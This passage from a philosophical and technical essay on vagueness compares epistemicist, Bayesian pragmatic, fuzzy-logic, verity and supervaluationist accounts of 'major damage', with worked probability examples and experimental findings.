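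An epistemicist has a better reply. She can say that uncertainty about a cutoff counts as vagueness only if no inquiry could remove it, whereas a reference book can settle how long a metric mile is. But this reply depends on the theory's explanation of why cutoffs are unknowable, which Wright, Magidor and Kearns found inadequate. Grove also keeps probability, proposing to represent both phenomena as probabilistic knowledge of meaning while keeping them formally separate. This suggests that the latent-cutoff model needs an addition more than a replacement.

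### Silence without ignorance

Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, argues against the assumption that there is something we don't know in a borderline case. People are reluctant to answer yes or no when asked whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". They are also reluctant to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, but that is because they don't know.

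To explain the difference, Dorr imagines two foragers who can only hoot or yelp. When one of them finds a fruit tree, she hoots if it has a lot of fruit and yelps if it has little. Her partner adjusts his expectations smoothly, without a jump at any particular number of fruit. If he can see that she has found a tree, but not how much fruit is on it, she can also stay silent. For a middling tree, a hoot would make him expect too much and a yelp too little, so she has a reason to keep quiet. He can work this out, and comes to take silence as a sign of a middling tree. She stays silent to avoid misleading him, even if she has counted every fruit.

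Dorr then compares two questions put to someone who can see only that a glass is between 60 and 70 percent full. "I don't know" is the right answer to "Is it at least 65 percent full?" But it would be a misleading answer to "Is it pretty full?", because the questioner would conclude that the person can't see the glass well. "It's about two-thirds full" would be better. Likewise, someone who has read the survey would not say "I don't know" when asked whether the 50 million storm did major damage.

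An epistemicist can accept all of this behavior. "I don't know" may be misleading because listeners take it to be about the water level, even if there is also an unknowable truth about whether the glass is pretty full. Dorr's own position also faces a difficulty. He accepts that the glass is either pretty full or not, so if nobody knows which, everybody seems to be ignorant of something. To avoid this conclusion, he refuses to say that nobody knows. He suggests instead that it is indeterminate whether the person looking at the glass knows that it is pretty full. He says that almost everyone who has written on the question disagrees, but he thinks the alternative is worse because it would commit us to claims such as that each person has a mass to the nearest gram that we could never find out, however accurately we weighed them.

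Even a reader who rejects his view of knowledge can learn something from the foragers. The partner's expectations are coherent and useful even though he never asks at what number of fruit a hoot becomes correct. He only needs to know how likely she is to hoot, yelp or stay silent for each amount. Likewise, the reporter's "major damage" can serve as evidence about the cost without a variable for whether the damage really was major.

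## How could a cutoff be learned from what people say?

A reporter who writes "major damage" gives evidence about both the storm and how she uses "major". A system that has only her sentence must estimate the cost of the damage and her cutoff for "major" together.

Suppose the damage was 30, 50 or 70 million dollars, each with probability 1/3, and the reporter's cutoff θ is 40 or 60 million, each with probability 1/2. She knows the damage, is truthful, and writes "major" whenever the damage reaches her cutoff. Each of the six combinations of damage and cutoff starts with probability 1/6. She would write "major" in only three of them: damage of 50 million with a cutoff of 40 million, 70 with 40, and 70 with 60. Once she has written "major", each of these three has probability 1/3. The damage was therefore 70 million with probability 2/3, and her cutoff is 40 million with probability 2/3.

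The probability that the damage was major depends on whose cutoff determines whether the claim is true. If it is the reporter's own, the claim is certainly true, because she writes "major" only when the damage reaches her cutoff. Suppose instead that it is a separate cutoff, independent of hers and equally likely to be 40 or 60. Damage of 70 is then always major, and damage of 50 is major half the time, so the claim has a probability of 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

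The gap widens once surveyors measure the damage at 50 million. A truthful reporter would call that major only if her cutoff were 40 million, so the claim is still certain by her own standard, but its probability falls to 1/2 by the separate standard. The system can't determine which standard to use from her sentence or the survey.

### Great damage or a low cutoff?

The reporter may have written "major" because her cutoff is high and the damage was great, or because her cutoff is low and the damage was moderate. Measuring the damage separates these explanations only for some storms. If the damage was 50 million, her cutoff must be 40 million. If it was 70 million, she would have written "major" with either cutoff, so each cutoff goes back to a probability of 1/2. To learn her cutoff, a system therefore needs measured storms with damage between the two possible cutoffs, including storms she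 declined to call major.

Reading more of her articles may not help if nobody has measured the storms. Suppose she calls two thirds of them major. If storms costing 30, 50 and 70 million are equally common in her region, a cutoff of 40 million would fit. But if a third of the storms cost 30 million and the rest cost 70 million, a cutoff of 60 million would produce the same rate, however many articles the system read. To tell the two cases apart, the system would need independent information about costs, such as insurance records.

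In both cases, the cost and the cutoff fully explain her sentence, so the factual latent from Requirement 4.6 adds nothing to the explanation.

### A speaker who weighs her words

The reporter in this example uses "major" whenever it is true, but people often leave true things unsaid because they would tell the listener too little. Lassiter and the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman included this tendency in a model of how people interpret vague adjectives, in *Adjectival vagueness in a Bayesian model of interpretation* (2017). The model has three parts, where d is the damage and ∝ means "is proportional to".

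A literal listener knows the cutoff, takes the sentence to be true, and rules out every cost below the cutoff:

L0(d | "major", θ) = P(d | d ≥ θ)

A speaker knows the cost and chooses between saying "major" and saying nothing. She prefers words that make the literal listener more confident of the actual cost, but speaking takes effort:

S1("major" | d, θ) ∝ exp(λ × [log L0(d | "major", θ) − effort])

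The number λ measures how consistently she picks the better option. Finally, a pragmatic listener, who knows neither the cost nor the cutoff, hears the word and asks which combinations would have led such a speaker to use it:

L1(d, θ | "major") ∝ S1("major" | d, θ) × P(d) × P(θ)

Before hearing the sentence, this listener treats all cutoffs as equally probable. Hearing it makes some more probable than others. If G is the share of storms that reach a given cutoff, saying "major" makes the storm's actual cost 1/G times as probable to the literal listener as it was before. The probability that the speaker calls a qualifying storm "major" is therefore 1/(1 + (e^effort × G)^λ). The table uses an effort of 2 and a λ of 3.

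| Share of storms that reach the cutoff | Probability that the speaker calls such a storm "major" | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.071 |
| 1% | above 0.999 | 0.010 |

The last column gives the relative weight of each cutoff after the listener hears "major". A very low cutoff loses probability because the word would fit most storms, so a speaker would rarely bother to say it. A very high one does too, because few storms would reach it and the speaker could rarely use the word. The cutoff that a tenth of storms reach has about sixteen times the weight of the lowest cutoff and seven times that of the highest.

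The same reasoning changes the results of the first example. With an effort of 1 and a λ of 3, a reporter calls a qualifying storm major with probability 0.14 if her cutoff is 40 and 0.57 if it is 60. The probability that her cutoff is 60 then rises from 1/3 to 0.67, and the probability that the damage was 70 million rises from 0.67 to 0.83.

Lassiter and Goodman offer the model as a psychological account of how people understand each other, and decline to answer the metaphysical question of whether vague words have cutoffs. Cremers and Kalvelyte (2024), in *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences*, still classify most models of this type as implementations of the epistemic approach. In these models, each sentence is true or false once θ has a value, and people can only estimate that value. A modeler can use them without believing that the value exists.

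### The trouble with "not major"

The model handles negation badly. Suppose the speaker chooses between "The damage was not major" and silence. A listener who hears the sentence now favors cutoffs that few storms fall below, since only those make "not major" informative. With the numbers in the table, the most favored cutoff is one that about a tenth of storms fall below. The listener would conclude that the damage was probably among the smallest on record, whereas most people would conclude only that it was ordinary or small. The listener also infers a high cutoff from "major" and a low one from "not major", as if "not" changed the meaning of "major".

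Keeping one cutoff throughout a conversation would remove the mismatch, but listeners would need to learn the cutoff from something besides the sentence they are interpreting. A more radical answer gives up cutoffs and truth conditions. The meaning of "major" would be a function that gives, for each cost, the probability that a speaker uses the word, and speakers would learn it by trial and error from which uses succeeded. Like the hoots in Dorr's example, the word would be evidence about costs without needing a cutoff.

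### Cutoffs as conventions

In Lassiter and Goodman's model, the listener works out the cutoff anew for each sentence. *Meaning and Use of Gradable Adjectives* (Qing and Franke, 2014) proposes instead that a community settles on cutoffs that make communication efficient, and that speakers already know roughly where those cutoffs are.

They measure a cutoff's efficiency by the probability a literal listener gives to the actual value, averaged over the possible cases. In the storm example, with a cutoff of 60 million, the speaker says "major" only when the damage is 70 million, and the listener then gives 70 a probability of 1. In the other two cases she says nothing, and the actual damage keeps its probability of 1/3. The average is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. With a cutoff of 40, "major" leaves the listener undecided between 50 and 70, and the average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. So 60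 is the more efficient cutoff.

Speakers do not all adopt the best cutoff. The probability of a cutoff is proportional to exp(λ × efficiency). With a λ of 10, a cutoff of 60 has a probability of 0.75 and a cutoff of 40 has 0.25. Someone calls the 50 million storm major if their cutoff is at or below 50, which has a probability of 0.25.

To test the model, Qing and Franke showed 96 people sets of 36 pictures, such as cartoon characters of various heights, and asked them to tick every one they would call "tall", "big", "dark" or "full". They varied how many items of each size a set contained. When a set had many large items, people ticked fewer of the small ones, as the model predicts. For three of the four adjectives, Qing and Franke had estimated the model's settings from an earlier experiment by other researchers. The model's predictions closely matched the new choices, with an R² (a measure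 of fit from 0 to 1) of 0.96, or 0.90 when they left out the cases where the model was nearly certain.

Efficiency alone did not explain the results, however. Each adjective also needed its own adjustment, which raised its cutoffs, and the adjustment was much larger for "full" than for "tall". Williamson claims that usage fixes a cutoff. Qing and Franke give a reason why usage might favor some cutoffs over others, but their account gives a probability distribution over cutoffs and does not identify one as correct.

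### Judging truth and guessing the facts

A model can predict what people learn from "tall" without predicting when they think it is true. Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention*, tested the two predictions separately, using 48 sets of five pictures. The objects in each set differed in only one property, such as height or straightness. They paired each set with two opposite adjectives, making 96 items.

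In the first experiment, 97 people chose the most likely object in each set without seeing any adjective, which gave the researchers a prior for each set. In the second, 116 people read a sentence such as "It is tall" and clicked on every picture it "appropriately describes", which the researchers treated as a judgement of truth. In the third, 135 people read, for example, that a speaker had seen a candle and that it was tall, and then guessed which of five candles it was.

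The researchers fed the priors into Lassiter and Goodman's model and into a version of the convention model from Qing and Franke's *Gradable Adjectives, Vagueness and Optimal Language Use*. They predicted judgements of truth with the latent-cutoff formula, replacing the cost with the object's position on the scale. The table gives the R² for each model.

| Adjectives | Lassiter and Goodman: truth | Lassiter and Goodman: guesses | Qing and Franke: truth | Qing and Franke: guesses |
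|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Such as "tall", "big" | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Such as "straight", "empty" | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Such as "bent", "striped" | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Overall, both models predicted people's guesses about the object better than their judgements of truth. But the adjectives in the last two rows have a natural cutoff at one end of the scale, such as perfectly straight for a pole. People judging truth mostly used that cutoff, which Lassiter and Goodman's model failed to predict. "Major", like "tall" and "big", has no such endpoint. For "tall" and "big", Lassiter and Goodman's model predicted truth better than guesses, and Qing and Franke's did almost equally well on both. So the overall result is weak evidence against using these models for "major".

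In a further analysis, Xiang and colleagues worked backward from the judgements of truth to the cutoffs that would have produced them, and put those cutoffs into the convention model. For words like "tall", the R² for guesses fell from 0.78 to 0.58. Mixing these cutoffs with the original ones raised it to 0.80. People may therefore use somewhat different standards when they interpret a sentence and when they judge whether it is true. If so, a system that learned θ from how listeners interpret "major" would not have learned exactly when people count the word as true of something. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and a five-position scale can locate a cutoff only roughly.

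The results also depend on how one measures the prior. When Xiang and colleagues asked people to rate every object's likelihood with a slider, the ratings were nearly equal for all five. With these priors, the models no longer predicted the differences between kinds of adjective.

### Speakers who do not know the facts

Lassiter and Goodman's speaker knows the exact cost, but reporters often write before the surveyors have finished. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, study how vague words can help a speaker who is unsure. Their example is a guest who couldn't count the people at a party. She is certain there were between 40 and 100, thinks 70 is the most likely number, and is 80 percent confident that there were between 60 and 80. If she says "between 40 and 100", she leaves out most of what she believes, but if she narrows it to "between 60 and 80",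 she may be wrong. By saying "around 70", she can tell the listener that numbers near 70 are the most likely without ruling out 55 or 85.

They explain this by treating "around" as an interval of unknown width. Suppose a storm cost 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 million, with equal probability, and someone says it cost "around 50 million". The word might allow a difference of 0, 10 or 20 million, also with equal probability. A cost of 50 fits all three widths, 40 and 60 fit two, and 30 and 70 fit only one. After hearing the sentence, the listener gives 50 a probability of 3/9, 40 and 60 a probability of 2/9 each, and 30 and 70 a probability of 1/9 each. The listener's beliefs now peak at 50, although no single interval would have produced a peak.

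Égré and colleagues prove that, in a related model that allows for uncertain speakers, a speaker's choice of words depends only on the range of values she considers possible, not on how likely she thinks each one is. That model therefore can't explain why the guest prefers "around 70".

A speaker's uncertainty also makes her cutoff harder to learn. In the first example, the reporter wrote "major" and a survey later put the damage at 50 million, so her cutoff had to be 40. Suppose instead that she mistakes damage of 50 million for 70 million with probability 0.2. She would then write "major" about this storm with probability 0.2 if her cutoff were 60, and with probability 1 if it were 40. The probability that her cutoff is 40 is therefore 1/1.2, or 0.83. A system that ignored such mistakes would wrongly attribute errors in her estimates to her cutoff.

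### Many speakers

If two truthful, well-informed reporters disagree about whether damage of 50 million is major, they must be using different cutoffs. The natural way to model this is to give each speaker her own cutoff, drawn from a distribution for the whole population. Suppose the cutoffs follow a bell curve with an average of 48 million and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 million.

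With more data, the system can estimate the average cutoff more precisely. If it could find each speaker's cutoff exactly, its typical error about the average would be 5/√100, or 0.5 million, after 100 speakers and 0.05 million after 10,000. It would also estimate the spread more precisely, but speakers' cutoffs would still vary with a standard deviation of 5 million. About 66 percent of speakers have a cutoff at or below 50 million, so as data accumulates, the system's probability that the next speaker would call damage of 50 million major approaches 0.66.

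Vague words about time show how much disagreement can remain. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) models "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago". It uses ratings of how well each expression fits six events, such as a vacation or brushing one's teeth, after seven lengths of time. A hundred people rated each event, giving 16,800 ratings. The model first adjusts the elapsed time to the event, then applies a curve for the expression. A month after a vacation, the fitted curves give "recently" about 0.6 and "just" about 0.3. A month after someone brushed their teeth, both are nearly 0.

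On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions differed from individual ratings by an average of 0.20. A model with a separate curve for each pairing of event and expression had the same average error, although it used 24 fitted functions instead of 10. Part of this error must come from people giving different ratings to the same sentence, which no single curve can match. Kenneweg and colleagues follow Williamson and interpret the curves as uncertainty about sharp boundaries. But they fitted the curves to ratings of how well a word applies, and the fit would be just as good if the curves represented degrees of truth.

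The share of speakers who *use* a word is also a poor guide to whether it applies. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, make this point against the economist Barton Lipman, who equated vagueness with speakers varying their words for the same thing. In a language without the word "square", people might call a square a "rectangle" half the time and a "rhombus" the other half, even though it is a clear case of both. Similarly, half of all reporters might describe a 2 billion dollar storm as "catastrophic" and never write "major", though all would agree that the damage was major. A system that estimates the share for "major" therefore needs people's verdicts on whether the word applies, rather than counts of how often they choose it.

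### What is left for the factual latent to refer to?

Given the cost of the storm and the full distribution of cutoffs, the system can predict as well as anyone could how often people will call the damage major. But the factual latent for "The damage was major" still needs a value, and the model is compatible with several ways to define it.

The latent could refer to the cutoff of whoever made the statement. A truthful, well-informed reporter would then always be right. If a reporter with a cutoff of 45 million said the damage from the 50 million storm was major, and another with a cutoff of 55 million said it was not, both would be right and they would not contradict each other. The sentence would mean almost the same as "The reporter considers the damage major".

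It could instead refer to the cutoff of a speaker chosen at random, which gives a probability of 0.66. That number is useful for predicting verdicts, but it reflects the random choice of speaker, and a different choice could give a different answer about the same storm.

A third candidate is the average cutoff, which is 48 million. With enough data, the probability that damage of 50 million is major then approaches 1, even though a third of speakers would deny it. Which kind of average to use is also arbitrary. If three speakers have cutoffs of 44, 45 and 64 million, the mean is 51 million and the median is 45 million, so damage of 50 million is major if the cutoff is the median but not if it is the mean.

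An epistemicist would say that the latent refers to the word's real cutoff, which individual speakers only approximate. If their errors cancel out, their average gives the real cutoff, which is then knowable after all. But speakers might all err in the same direction. Asking more of them wouldn't correct that error, so the answer would depend on how large a shared error the designer expects. If the designer assumes that this error follows a bell curve centered on zero, the probability that damage of 50 million is major settles at 0.84 with a standard deviation of 2 million, and at 0.58 with a standard deviation of 10 million.

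All these definitions are compatible with the same predictions about what reporters will write, so no amount of text can show which is correct. A prior that favors shorter programs might assign a higher probability to one definition because it takes fewer symbols to write, but that is a poor reason to think it gives the meaning of "major".

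## Can a statement be true to a degree?

Anyone searching for the right cutoff assumes that damage of 50 million dollars either is major or is not. Degree theorists drop that assumption and say that the statement "the damage is major" can be partly true. If its degree of truth rises evenly from 0 at 40 million to 1 at 60 million, then damage of 50 million is major to degree 0.5, and damage of 55 million to degree 0.75.

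The flat distribution over θ gave the same numbers, but those numbers measured uncertainty, whereas a degree of truth is a property of the statement itself.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that vagueness requires degrees of truth, as Williams (2011) explains in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book on the subject. For Smith, a word is vague if statements applying it to two very similar things are always very similar in respect of truth. A sharp cutoff in cost breaks this rule, because one dollar separates a complete truth from a complete falsehood. If truth comes in degrees, it can change as gradually as the cost does.

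### Rules for combining degrees

The engineer Lotfi Zadeh developed the best-known mathematics for this idea. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) defines a fuzzy set as one in which each object has a grade of membership from 0 to 1. For example, in the set of numbers "much greater than 1", he gave 10 a grade of 0.2, 100 a grade of 0.95 and 500 a grade of 1. He called such an assignment precise but subjective. He insisted that fuzzy sets have nothing to do with statistics, because their imprecision comes from the lack of a sharp criterion for membership, not from chance.

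Applied to statements, his rules are:

- "not A" has degree 1 − a
- "A and B" has the smaller of the degrees a and b
- "A or B" has the larger of the two

If "The damage was major" has degree 0.75 and "The response was slow" has degree 0.4, joining them with "and" gives 0.4 and joining them with "or" gives 0.75.

The logicians Jan Łukasiewicz and Alfred Tarski had presented a different system in 1930. In its modern form, if A and B have degrees a and b, "A and B" has degree a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. "If A then B" has degree 1 − a + b, up to a maximum of 1, so it is completely true unless B is less true than A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* explains why this "and" is appealing: using a partly true assumption twice might lower the degree of truth more than using it once. For example, if A has degree 0.75, "A and A" has degree 0.5, and "A and A and A" has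 degree 0.25.

Both systems are truth-functional, which means that the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts.

### What happens to the sorites

In the earlier 20-step argument from 60 million down to 40 million, the premise "If damage of 53 million is major, so is damage of 52 million" joins statements true to degrees 0.65 and 0.60, so Łukasiewicz's rule gives it 1 − 0.65 + 0.60 = 0.95. The other 19 premises also get 0.95. People accept each premise because it is nearly true, but the losses of 0.05 add up over the 20 steps, and the degree of truth falls from 1 to 0.

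Whether the sorites argument is valid depends on how validity is defined once truth has degrees. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, compares several definitions. On a popular one, the conclusion of a valid argument is never less true than its least true premise. The sorites is then invalid, but so is the basic inference it uses, from "A" and "If A then B" to "B". If A has degree 0.5 and B has 0.2, "If A then B" has 0.7, and B is less true than either premise. Another definition requires only that completely true premises lead to a completely true conclusion. The sorites is then valid, but it doesn't establish its conclusion because its premises are not all completely true. This definition also gives no guidance about any other argument with a slightly vague premise. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington complained that such definitions leave us "inferentially impotent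 in the presence of vagueness".

That criticism of Łukasiewicz's "if" is slightly too strong. Under his rule, B falls short of 1 by at most the sum of the shortfalls of A and "If A then B". If both premises are true to degree 0.95, the conclusion is true to at least degree 0.90, so a reasoner can keep track of how much truth an inference might lose.

The general premise, that a million dollars never makes the difference, is more awkward. Fuzzy logicians usually give a generalization the degree of its least true instance, which here is 0.95. This fits the fact that people believe the premise, whereas the cutoff model gave it a probability of 0. But Keefe objects that two premises, one completely true and the other nearly so, now lead to a plainly false conclusion, so we could not trust even short arguments. A defender can answer that the argument only looks short, because it uses the general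 premise 20 times and each use lowers the conclusion's degree of truth by 0.05.

Smith gives up this explanation of the premises' appeal. He reads "If A then B" as "not A, or B", so the step from 50 to 49 million is true only to degree 0.5, the larger of 0.5 and 0.45. He also calls an argument valid if premises with degrees of truth above 0.5 guarantee a conclusion with a degree of at least 0.5. In a standard logical language, the arguments that meet this definition are exactly the classically valid ones. The drawback, as Keefe points out, is that a valid argument can have premises that are very nearly true and a conclusion that is barely half true.

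### The half-true contradiction

The main objection to truth-functional degrees takes only a few lines. Suppose that "The damage was major" has degree 0.5.

1. Its negation then has degree 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
2. "The damage was major and the damage was major" adds nothing to "The damage was major", so it has degree 0.5.
3. "The damage was major and the damage was not major" is a contradiction, so it has degree 0.
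4. Both compounds join two statements of degree 0.5 with "and". If the degree of a compound depends only on the degrees of its parts, they must have the same degree, which contradicts lines 2 and 3.

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) argued against giving borderline statements a third truth value, "indefinite", and extended the argument to degrees of truth. In his example, a blob of color is on the border between pink and red and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" is borderline, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, since nothing can be both. Fine called such logical links between borderline statements penumbral connections. They can't be worked out from the degrees of the separate statements.

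Every rule for "and" has to give up something:

| Rule for "and" | "Major and major" | "Major and not major" |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product (multiply the degrees) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 |
| Probability (not truth-functional) | 0.5 | 0 |

A defender of the minimum rule can deny that a borderline contradiction is plainly false. A speaker asked whether damage of 50 million was major might well say "It was and it wasn't", and some people in experiments accept sentences of this form. Smith complains that the objection to the rule has usually rested on intuitions that not everyone shares. He also doubts that someone who knows what "major" means must give any particular verdict on a compound borderline sentence.

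But "It was and it wasn't" may only mean that the damage was major by one standard and not by another, which is not a contradiction. The reply is also harder to defend when the statement compares two storms. The minimum rule gives "Damage of 50 million is major and damage of 55 million is not" a degree of truth of 0.25, but it is hard to imagine anyone calling that statement a quarter true.

Łukasiewicz's "and" correctly gives this sentence 0. But it gives "Damage of 50 million is major and damage of 55 million is major" 0.25, which is too low, because that sentence seems exactly as true as its first half. Fuzzy logicians can keep both the minimum and Łukasiewicz's rule and choose between them. On a single scale, their results always agree with the cutoff model if they use the minimum when both statements become truer as the cost rises, and Łukasiewicz's rule when one becomes truer and the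 other less true. But to choose the right rule, they must know how the two statements are related, and Fine said the degrees lack that information.

### Edgington's verities

Edgington keeps degrees, which she calls verities, but gives up truth-functionality. Verities combine as probabilities do. The conditional verity of B given A is the verity B would have if we decided to count A as definitely true. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the conditional verity of B given A.

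If we count damage of 50 million as major, we must count damage of 55 million as major too. "Both are major" therefore gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and "50 million is major but 55 million is not" gets 0.5 × 0 = 0. Starting from the larger amount gives the same answer. If we count 55 million as major, the borderline range shrinks to between 40 and 55 million, and 50 million lies two thirds of the way up it. The verity of "both are major" is again 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. A contradiction always gets 0, because once we count the damage as major, "not major" gets 0.

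Adams showed that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The same limit holds for how far statements fall short of verity 1, or clear truth. Edgington compares the sorites to a writer who believes every sentence in her book but admits in the preface that there must be a mistake somewhere. The writer is rational, since many small doubts add up to a large one.

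Keefe argues that the two cases differ. The author does not believe that everything in her book is true, but people do believe that a tiny difference never matters, even though this general claim has verity 0. Edgington replies that we should understand the general claim through its instances, each of which is nearly true. Keefe answers that people have never considered most of the instances, and accept any given one because they already think that such a small difference cannot matter. If she is right, how convincing a general or compound sentence seems is a poor guide to its verity, so a reasoner can't safely use it to assign the numbers the theory requires.

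It is also unclear what verities measure. Edgington describes them as closeness to clear truth and denies that they are truth values, which leads Keefe to ask why a conclusion with no verity should be false. Edgington suggests that her account and ordinary two-valued semantics are compatible descriptions of the same phenomenon. *Verities and truth-values* disagrees, arguing that two-valued semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how the two are related. Decock and Douven (2017) note that Edgington doesn't explain where verities come from or why they should obey the laws of probability. They try to explain both through how concepts relate to one another in a space of similarities, an approach that suits words with typical examples.

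Verities for "major" agree with the probabilities from the cutoff model in every calculation above, so a system could switch from one interpretation to the other without any change to its code. A designer therefore can't use these calculations to choose between the two interpretations.

### Belief as expected truth value

Before the survey, a system is uncertain about the cost, and the statement may also turn out to be partly true. Smith proposes that a person's degree of belief in a statement should be its expected truth value, a single number that reflects both the uncertainty and the partial truth. It is calculated by multiplying the statement's degree of truth in each possible situation by the probability of that situation, then adding the results.

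Suppose the storm cost either 55 or 30 million, with equal probability. "The damage was major" is true to degree 0.75 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the degree of belief in it should be 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375. This formula gives an ordinary probability when no borderline cases are possible, and the degree of truth when the cost is known.

The cutoff model also gives 0.375 here, and the two models differ only on compound statements. With the minimum rule, "The damage was major and it was not" has an expected truth value of 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.125, while its probability in the cutoff model is 0. Williams sees a conflict within Smith's view. If the cost is known to be 50 million, then under the formula we should have 0.5 confidence in the contradiction, but the contradiction is inconsistent in Smith's logic, and we shouldn't believe inconsistent things at all. Smith can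 keep both the formula and the logic only if the logic is no longer a guide to what people should believe.

His case for a single number starts by treating a degree of belief as the strength of a tendency to act as if something were true. Someone may be unsure whether a dog is dangerous, partly because she can't see it well and partly because it is a borderline case, but she can't both back away slowly and run.

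Smith's proposal also repairs the Dutch book argument, which depended on exactly one of the two bets paying out. If a $100 bet pays in proportion to the degree of truth, the two bets together return $100 whatever the degree, and a person who pays $105 for them again loses $5. Keefe replies that nobody could settle such bets.

Her main objection is that Smith's formula uses an objective quantity where it should use a subjective one. If two reporters both know that the damage was 50 million, the formula assigns both a degree of belief of 0.5, even if one uses "major" generously and the other sparingly. Ordinary probability also relies on objective truth values, but there people can differ in how likely they think each situation is, which these reporters can't do because they both know the cost.

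One could answer by letting people be uncertain about the degree of truth. A reporter who thinks the degree of truth at 50 million is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8 would have a degree of belief of 0.6. This keeps the formula and allows disagreement, but it works only if there is a correct degree of truth for people to be wrong about.

Keefe also doubts that degrees of belief in vague statements correspond to tendencies to act. A person who wants coffee may have no inclination to drink something halfway between coffee and tea. If someone choosing a basketball team prefers the taller of two borderline tall players, that is because he is taller, and the word "tall" plays no part in the explanation. A relief fund that pays more for greater damage could likewise base its payments on the cost of the damage and ignore degrees of truth.

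A single number may omit too much, even as an ideal for a machine. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) argues that two rational people with the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief can make different decisions. The storm that cost either 30 or 70 million would be an example. It gets the same 0.5 as a storm known to have cost 50 million, but only the first is worth paying to survey. Smith could reply that different beliefs about the cost explain the different decisions. That seems right, as long as the system reports its estimate of the cost along with the 0.5.

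### What fixes the degree?

Critics say that degree theorists replace one implausible boundary with infinitely many, since there must now be an exact cost at which the degree of truth first rises above 0, another at which it passes 0.5, and so on. The way people use "major" didn't seem to fix θ, and it doesn't seem to fix whether the degree at 50 million is 0.5 or 0.47 either.

Smith concedes that no single assignment of degrees of truth is the correct one. Williams explains that, for Smith, language has many acceptable interpretations, which draw the boundaries between degrees in different places. Smith doesn't count this as vagueness, because he thinks vagueness is the gradual change in how true a statement is from one case to the next.

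The Scientist AI could use its two-valued variables to represent degrees of truth. One variable could stand for the statement "'The damage was major' is true to degree 0.5 or more", and from enough statements like this the AI could calculate an expected truth value. But if acceptable interpretations assign "The damage was major" degrees from 0.45 to 0.55 when the damage is 50 million, the statement about its degree has no settled truth value either. The designers would then face their original difficulty again with statements about degrees.

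### Degrees in machine systems

Neurosymbolic systems combine learning from data with logical rules, and many use fuzzy logic because its smooth rules are easy to optimize. Their designers often care more about this convenience than about vagueness.

Probabilistic soft logic gives each statement a value from 0 to 1 and each rule a weight. Take the rule "If a reliable reporter calls the damage major, it was major", with a weight of 2. If the reporter wrote "major" (value 1) and has a reliability of 0.8, Łukasiewicz's "and" gives the condition a value of 1 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.8. When "The damage was major" has a value h below 0.8, the rule falls short by 0.8 − h. A second rule, with a weight of 1, favors "not major" and falls short by h. The system picks the value of h with the smallest total weighted shortfall, which is 0.8.

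The "probabilistic" part applies to whole assignments of values. An assignment with a smaller total shortfall is more probable. So 0.8 is the most probable value of h, not the probability that the damage was major. The system's developers add to the ambiguity by deriving the same optimization problem from fuzzy logic, from approximate probabilities of two-valued statements, and from a method of choosing truth values at random. All three derivations give the same answer, but it is a degree of truth only in the derivation from fuzzy logic.

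Logic Tensor Networks use a neural network for each predicate. A network for "major" might take a description of a storm and return a number for how true it is that the storm is major. Fuzzy rules combine these numbers, and training adjusts the networks to make the rules and the labeled examples as true as possible. A common setup computes "and" by multiplying degrees of truth, so a storm that is major to degree 0.5 is "major and not major" to degree 0.25.

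Such a network may return 0.5 because the storm is borderline or because the description leaves out the cost. Suppose a photograph is too blurred to show whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and the networks return 0.5 for each. These numbers express uncertainty, but the fuzzy rules treat them as degrees of truth. The minimum rule gives "It is a cat and a dog" 0.5, and the product rule gives it 0.25. The right answer is 0, because no animal is both.

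DeepProbLog, another neurosymbolic system, treats a network's outputs as probabilities of facts that are either true or false. It calculates the probability of a conclusion by adding up the probabilities of the combinations of facts in which the conclusion holds, so a contradiction always gets 0. But if a designer enters whether each of two storms is major as independent facts, without a shared cutoff, "50 million is major and 55 million is not" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 instead of 0.

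Some models of word meaning represent a word by a probability distribution over the things it describes. Emerson points out that the density at a point (how thickly probability is packed there) doesn't measure how well a general word applies. "Animal" spreads its probability over many more kinds of thing than "dog" does, so its density at any particular dog is lower, even though the dog is completely an animal.

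## Can a borderline statement be neither true nor false?

In the same paper that argued against degrees of truth, Fine proposed that a borderline statement is neither true nor false. He regarded vagueness as a shortage of meaning. His example was an invented word, "nice", defined for whole numbers by only two rules: numbers above 15 are nice, and numbers below 13 are not. The rules don't cover 14, so studying 14 more closely would not show whether it is nice. On this view, speakers have settled whether "major" applies below 40 million dollars and above 60 million, but not in between.

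A precisification of "major" is a way of making the word exact that fits everything speakers have settled about its use. In the storm example, each cutoff from 40 to 60 million gives one precisification. A statement is supertrue if it is true on all of them and superfalse if it is false on all of them. Supervaluationists identify truth with supertruth and falsity with superfalsity. In Fine's words, "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". "The damage was major" is therefore true of a 70 million storm and false of a 30 million storm. It is neither true nor false of a 50 million storm, because a cutoff of 45 million makes it true and a cutoff of 55 million makes it false.

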